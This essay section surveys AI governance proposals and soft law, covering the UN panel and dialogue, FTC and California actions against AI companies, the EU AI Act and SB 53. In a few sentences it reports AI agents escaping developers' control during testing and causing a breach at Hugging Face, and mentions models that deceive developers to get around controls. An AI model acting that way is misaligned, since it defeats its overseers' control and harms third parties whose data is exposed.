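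Cihon, Maas and Kemp could not tell whether the bodies working on AI would organise themselves or conflict. They recommended measuring this before creating a new institution, by tracking whether the bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps. They suggested that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's board of agency heads could review the results. This would give an existing institution one of the GGCC's main tasks and avoid what they called "a fate worse than fragmentation", the risk of locking in a badly designed new institution.

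### The 2023 framework and the Global AI Observatory

Wallach returned to the subject when generative AI made governments take more interest in it. In June 2023 the Carnegie Council and the IEEE's standards association ran expert workshops in Paris and Geneva. The resulting framework, which Wallach and his colleague Anja Kaspersen submitted to the UN's technology envoy that September, appears in Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). It has five parts:

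- A neutral technical organisation would identify which laws, standards and best practices had gained the widest acceptance.
- A Global AI Observatory (GAIO) would report on AI systems and their effects.
- A body with limited enforcement powers would promote compliance with global standards, perhaps through a "technology passport" that many countries recognise.
- A set of certification methods would let outsiders, and not the developers, check whether a system meets the standards.
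- Free technical tools would help regulators and others to audit AI systems.

Geoff Mulgan of University College London, Thomas Malone of MIT and several colleagues wrote the detailed plan for the observatory. They modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but wanted it to work much faster. The observatory would run a global database of AI incidents and a registry of the most consequential systems. It would also collect data on AI investment and use, study AI's effects on areas such as jobs and health, offer model laws to governments, and publish an annual report.

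In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen listed the governance coordinating committee, the GGCC and the global governance network among previous proposals for something similar to the observatory. The proposals were similar, but the GGCC would mainly have tracked programmes for governing AI, which their sponsors usually want to publicise, while the observatory would mainly track AI systems and accidents, which companies often prefer to keep secret. Mulgan and his colleagues acknowledged this secrecy, but a voluntary observatory could not order a company to report.

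Wallach's view of hard law had changed too. According to the 2013 slides, a coordinating committee should avoid regulation where possible. In 2023 he, Reuel and Kaspersen wrote that the speed of AI development "cries out for an international hard law regime with enforcement authority". They preferred a treaty but thought governance could not wait for one. Of the framework's five parts, only the body with enforcement powers would need a treaty. The rest could start under soft law and later support a treaty if governments agreed on one.

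Wallach and Marchant cited as a precedent the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments first adopted without binding force. The example shows that soft law can prepare the way for binding law, but not how often it does. A government that doesn't want a treaty could also point to a working voluntary system as a reason not to negotiate one.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN has since created two bodies that do part of what Wallach and Marchant wanted. In 2024 the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global AI fund, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion*. Ermert's *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform* reports that the plans also included a central AI secretariat. Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue in September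 2024, and the General Assembly adopted their terms without a vote on 26 August 2025. The 2023 submission shows that Wallach's ideas had reached the UN, but not that they influenced the decision.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. They review existing research and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with up to two updates, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. A July 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) limited both to non-military AI, which would exclude autonomous weapons, one of Wallach and Marchant's main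 examples.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. ICGAI had hoped for 450 people. The UN was also entitled to invite every government, whereas Wallach had to persuade governments one at a time.

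The two bodies cover the GGCC's seven planned functions unevenly:

| Planned function of the GGCC | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Collect all governance programmes in one place | No; it reviews research | In part; participants share best practices |
| Monitor programmes for gaps and overlaps | No | In part; it aims to connect initiatives, but meets for only two days a year |
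| Give early warning of new problems | Yes, through its reports and updates | No |
| Score programmes | In part; it plans a brief on how well governance instruments work | No |
| Provide a forum for interested parties | No | Yes |
| Inform the public and the media | Yes, on AI and its effects | In part, through the co-chairs' summary |
| Negotiate a partnership on a specific problem | No | No |

The panel comes closest to the observatory. Its first report covers seven areas, from the technology itself to human rights and governance. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the panel more credible, but somebody else must turn its findings into proposals.

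An annual report is also a slow way to give early warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's testing of prerelease models led to a breach of internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants at a Brookings Institution meeting later that month discussed the breach and warned that incidents could be hard to compare across jurisdictions if they were reported in different ways. Mulgan's group had proposed a global incident database for this reason three years earlier.

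The Dialogue is the forum that Wallach and Marchant wanted. Its Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, similarly wanted it to connect existing initiatives and create synergies without duplicating their work, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. It meets for only two days a year, which leaves little time for this. A GGCC would have had permanent staff to follow hundreds of programmes between meetings and bring the parties together when programmes conflicted. Neither UN body has taken on continuous monitoring or negotiating partnerships, the tasks that most distinguished a coordinating committee from a conference or a research panel.

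### The major powers

In consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity differs widely between countries. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent.

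The United States sent a working-level representative to the Dialogue, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The American government has put more effort into Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. The EU, which has joined Pax Silica, called in its Geneva statement for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

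China is building its own institution. Less than two weeks after the Dialogue, it hosted a conference in Shanghai where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. No Western countries and few African countries joined. Some participants at the Brookings meeting considered it more about appearances than clear commitments. Even so, the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power now each lead their own forum, and either can take an issue there if it dislikes what happens at the UN.

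Participants at the same meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was as the "conductor of an orchestra", working through existing institutions rather than creating new frameworks. Wallach and Marchant had used the same comparison for the GGCC. Participants also noted that the panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

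## Voluntary rules and binding law, 2018–2026

In their 2018 conference paper, Wallach and Marchant proposed a committee that would promote codes for companies but could not enforce them. They suggested that consumer-protection agencies, courts, buyers and insurers could make companies follow the codes with powers they already had. The committee would bring these groups together and encourage them to rely on the same codes. Wallach and Marchant also wanted governments to punish those who broke a voluntary standard and caused harm, which would come close to making the standard law.

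### Consumer-protection agencies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "deceptive and unfair" business practices. Under Wallach and Marchant's plan, a coordinating committee would help write a code of best practice for AI, and companies would publicly promise to follow it. If a company broke its promise, the FTC could accuse it of misleading consumers, even though no law had required it to adopt the code. The FTC had already used this reasoning against companies that broke other public commitments.

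The approach only works on companies that make promises, so a cautious company could refuse to sign a code or sign one too vague to break.

The FTC is now using its consumer-protection powers to investigate AI companies. Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

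The FTC could use the marketing materials to compare what the companies said about safety with what they did, as Wallach and Marchant had in mind. But in its demands, the FTC only seeks evidence and doesn't allege that either company broke a voluntary code. The investigation could focus on something else, such as careless handling of customers' data.

California went further in November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July breach at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants court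 orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety and security promises deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

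The deception claim is the closest recent case to Wallach and Marchant's idea because it concerns statements that OpenAI chose to make. But those statements were the company's own assurances, not a pledge to follow an outside code. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public and doesn't depend on any promise. If California won on that claim alone, the case would not show that courts will enforce soft law.

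### Courts

In a negligence case, a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. If no regulation covers the matter, the court may look at private standards. Wallach and Marchant described these as both a shield and a sword. A company that followed a standard can cite it as evidence of care, and an injured person can cite a company's failure to follow it as evidence of carelessness. A widely accepted standard carries more weight, so the committee's endorsement could affect the outcome of a case.

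This route has an advantage over the FTC's, because a company can't avoid it by refusing to sign. A court can consider what careful companies do even if the defendant never promised to do the same.

Marchant originally wanted compliance with standards to give only partial protection from liability. A review of his work on autonomous vehicles in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, supported this caution on the grounds that manufacturers influence their own standards and full immunity for following them could weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Marchant and Buckwald later proposed, in *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, that US states protect AI systems from liability if they conform to recognised risk management standards. They argued that this would reduce risks without burdening companies with different rules in each state. The value of this protection would depend on the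 quality of the standard, and a company with sound risk management procedures can still release a dangerous product.

State legislatures have begun to give voluntary standards legal weight. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes states directing companies to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and to the international standard ISO 42001. A Texas law in force since January 2026, for example, protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with a framework such as NIST's. The voluntary framework affects the outcome only because the statute gives it legal effect. The protection applies only to enforcement by the state's attorney general and does not determine what counts as reasonable care when an injured person sues.

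### Buyers

Wallach and Marchant cited ISO 9000, a family of international standards for managing quality, as an example of pressure from buyers. An independent auditor can certify a company under one of them, ISO 9001. A company faces no penalty for lacking the certificate, but it cannot sell to the governments and large companies that require one. In Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), an interview in English, Marchant added that pressure could also come from sellers, with AI developers requiring their customers to follow a code.

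In December 2023, ISO published a comparable standard for managing AI systems, ISO 42001. A certificate shows that a company has a process for dealing with risks, but a buyer still has to test a particular model to find out whether it is biased or insecure.

The US government has used its purchasing power to set conditions for AI vendors without a new statute. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and to put these conditions in contracts. The administration wrote the principles itself rather than enforcing a standard that companies had agreed to or that an independent body certifies.

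### Insurers, journals and funders

Asbestos exposed insurers to enormous claims they had not foreseen, which gave them a strong reason to care about new technologies. Wallach and Marchant reported that liability insurers increasingly required companies handling nanomaterials to run a risk management programme, which often included a commitment to a voluntary code. They wanted a committee to help insurers and AI companies choose suitable standards, which companies that needed cover would then have to follow.

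Some insurers have responded to AI by refusing to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion may make the insured company more careful, because the company must pay for any harm itself, but the exclusion does not direct the company to follow any particular code of conduct.

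The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, is closer to what Wallach and Marchant wanted. It combines a voluntary standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, and cover depends on following the standard. An insurer that expects to pay for failures has reason to make the audits strict, but if it is also selling a new standard, it needs customers to pass them.

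Journals and research funders can set similar conditions. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals require authors to follow agreed standards. This works because academic scientists need to publish in those journals. Journals have much less influence over AI companies, which can release models and describe them on their own websites.

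### The 634 programmes

Indirect enforcement also requires enforceable codes. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant, at Arizona State University, compiled a database of 634 AI soft law programmes to find out what they contained. They included a programme if it met the definition of soft law, addressed the governance or management of AI, and had appeared by the end of 2019. They described each one using 14 variables, such as its origin and type, and labelled its text with 15 themes and 78 sub-themes. They searched mainly for programmes in English, but used Google Translate for some others.

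Gutierrez and Marchant wrote in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that about 90 percent of the AI soft law programmes they found dated from 2017 to 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, a post on the OECD's AI website, reports only 20 from 2001 to 2014. The public sector had created 36 percent of the total, so soft law was more than industry self-regulation. Few programmes came from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia.

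Only 31 percent publicly described any means of implementation or enforcement. The researchers counted both internal measures, such as staff training or an ethics committee, and external ones, such as third-party checks. Some organisations may have had measures they did not publish, which would make 31 percent too low. But the figure also includes measures that organisations described and may not have carried out, such as an ethics committee that never meets.

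The types of programme in the database were another obstacle to indirect enforcement. Recommendations, strategies and principles made up 79 percent. Standards (60 programmes) and certification or voluntary schemes (16), which buyers and courts can use most, together made up only 12 percent.

The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours less regulation, funded the wider soft law project, as Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclosed. That is a reason to read the project's recommendations with some care, although its main finding was unfavourable to soft law.

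The number of initiatives has continued to grow. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a later dataset that Marchant helped create, which covers more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies. It also reports overlapping and competing efforts, as Marchant and Wallach did in 2015.

### Calo's criticism and "Soft Law 2.0"

Ryan Calo, who had proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014, criticised reliance on soft law in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law*. It appeared in a *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for which Marchant co-wrote the editorial. Calo argued that publishing principles is no substitute for working out what AI changes and how the law should adapt, and can delay that work.

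*Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), an introduction to the subject, observed that organisations had often used their internal guidance as an argument against binding rules. It recommended combining voluntary and mandatory measures.

Marchant accepted part of the criticism. He told the Carnegie Council that soft law was in "crisis" because there were "too many principles and not enough implementation". As a remedy, Marchant and Gutierrez (2023), in *Soft Law 2.0*, proposed building incentives and enforcement into each programme from the start, which they presented as an "agile and effective" approach to governing AI. A code might require independent certification, or insurers might agree in advance to make compliance a condition of cover.

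They based it partly on case studies of earlier technologies, which had produced successes and many failures. Gutierrez identified three reasons why organisations had complied: they expected government to act if they didn't, they hoped to keep it from acting, or they saw some other benefit. The video game industry, for instance, created its own age ratings to keep Congress from imposing a system. The first two reasons depend on a credible threat of legislation, as the American committee's bargaining power did.

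Soft Law 2.0 is a good answer to the complaint that principles have no effect, but a weaker answer to Calo, because an effective code could still take the place of a law that the public needs. Marchant replied to this kind of worry in general terms, saying he was not against regulation and expected more of it over time. Voluntary codes need the most help from the law when they reduce companies' profits, as a rule against manipulating users would. Marchant acknowledged that AI companies have little reason to follow such guidelines.

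Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a compromise in which governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. They agree that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI well, but think that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, have more confidence in voluntary standards, if they come from an open process with many participants. Like Marchant, they call this approach "second-best".

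### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best test of Wallach and Marchant's prediction of "no regulation or bad regulation". In January 2019 Marchant thought it "safe to say" that comprehensive regulation of AI would not come for some time, unless a disaster provoked a drastic and badly designed response. No such disaster had occurred when the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

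The European Union's proposed AI Act would ban a few uses of AI, impose strict duties on high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most others to voluntary codes. In July 2021, Marchant expected it to take two or three years to become binding. It entered into force in August 2024, slightly later than he had estimated.

By then the pacing problem had affected the draft. The Commission had sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has many uses, from writing poems to screening applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and national governments were still working on the text. They added separate duties for general-purpose models and agreed on the final version in December 2023.

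Developers of these models must generally document them, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared.

Wallach and Marchant were therefore right that the rules would not be ready in time. They were less right about the quality of the rules, because legislators found and filled the gap before passing the Act. The delay helped, since a faster legislature might have passed the 2021 draft unchanged and then had to amend it.

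The Act also has some of the flexibility that Wallach and Marchant associated with soft law. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Better training methods could soon make this number a poor guide to what a model can do, but the Commission can change it without new legislation.

The bans took effect in February 2025, and most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, and in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the national governments agreed to delay them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

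The Commission's main reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Voluntary standards, which were supposed to be faster, were therefore holding up the binding rules. Writing precise rules for AI takes a long time whether or not a legislature does it. In 2019 Marchant listed 14 AI standards planned by the IEEE, all scheduled for completion by the end of 2021, but the one on algorithmic bias did not appear until January 2025.

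The United States fits the "no regulation" half of the prediction better, at least at the federal level. However, Marchant and Buckwald note that the federal government has also threatened states that regulate AI with limits on funding and with pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Slow procedures do not explain this effort to stop states from regulating.

### Voluntary commitments tied to statute

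The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign and follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that do not sign must show compliance in another way.

This solves much of the problem that only the "good guys" follow soft law. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act still applies to both. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from about 1,000 participants. This process resembled the coordinating committee that Wallach and Marchant had imagined, which would bring interested parties together, but the Commission's AI Office organised it, with statutory backing and a legal deadline. The experts still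 finished about two months late, only three weeks before the duties took effect.

Marchant wrote in 2019 that soft law sometimes "hardens" into regulation, and his example was a non-binding California resolution supporting the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers had drawn up in 2017. In September 2025, California's governor signed a binding law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). It built on frameworks that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing voluntarily, which describe how they test for and guard against catastrophic risks. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow such a framework and to explain how they use recognised standards.

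SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law thus puts into statute what Wallach and Marchant hoped the FTC would do. Companies can no longer avoid enforcement by making no commitments, but they can still commit to little because the law lets them decide most of what their frameworks contain.

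SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines these narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI might therefore fall outside the reporting rule, even though the state is suing the company for failing to disclose them.
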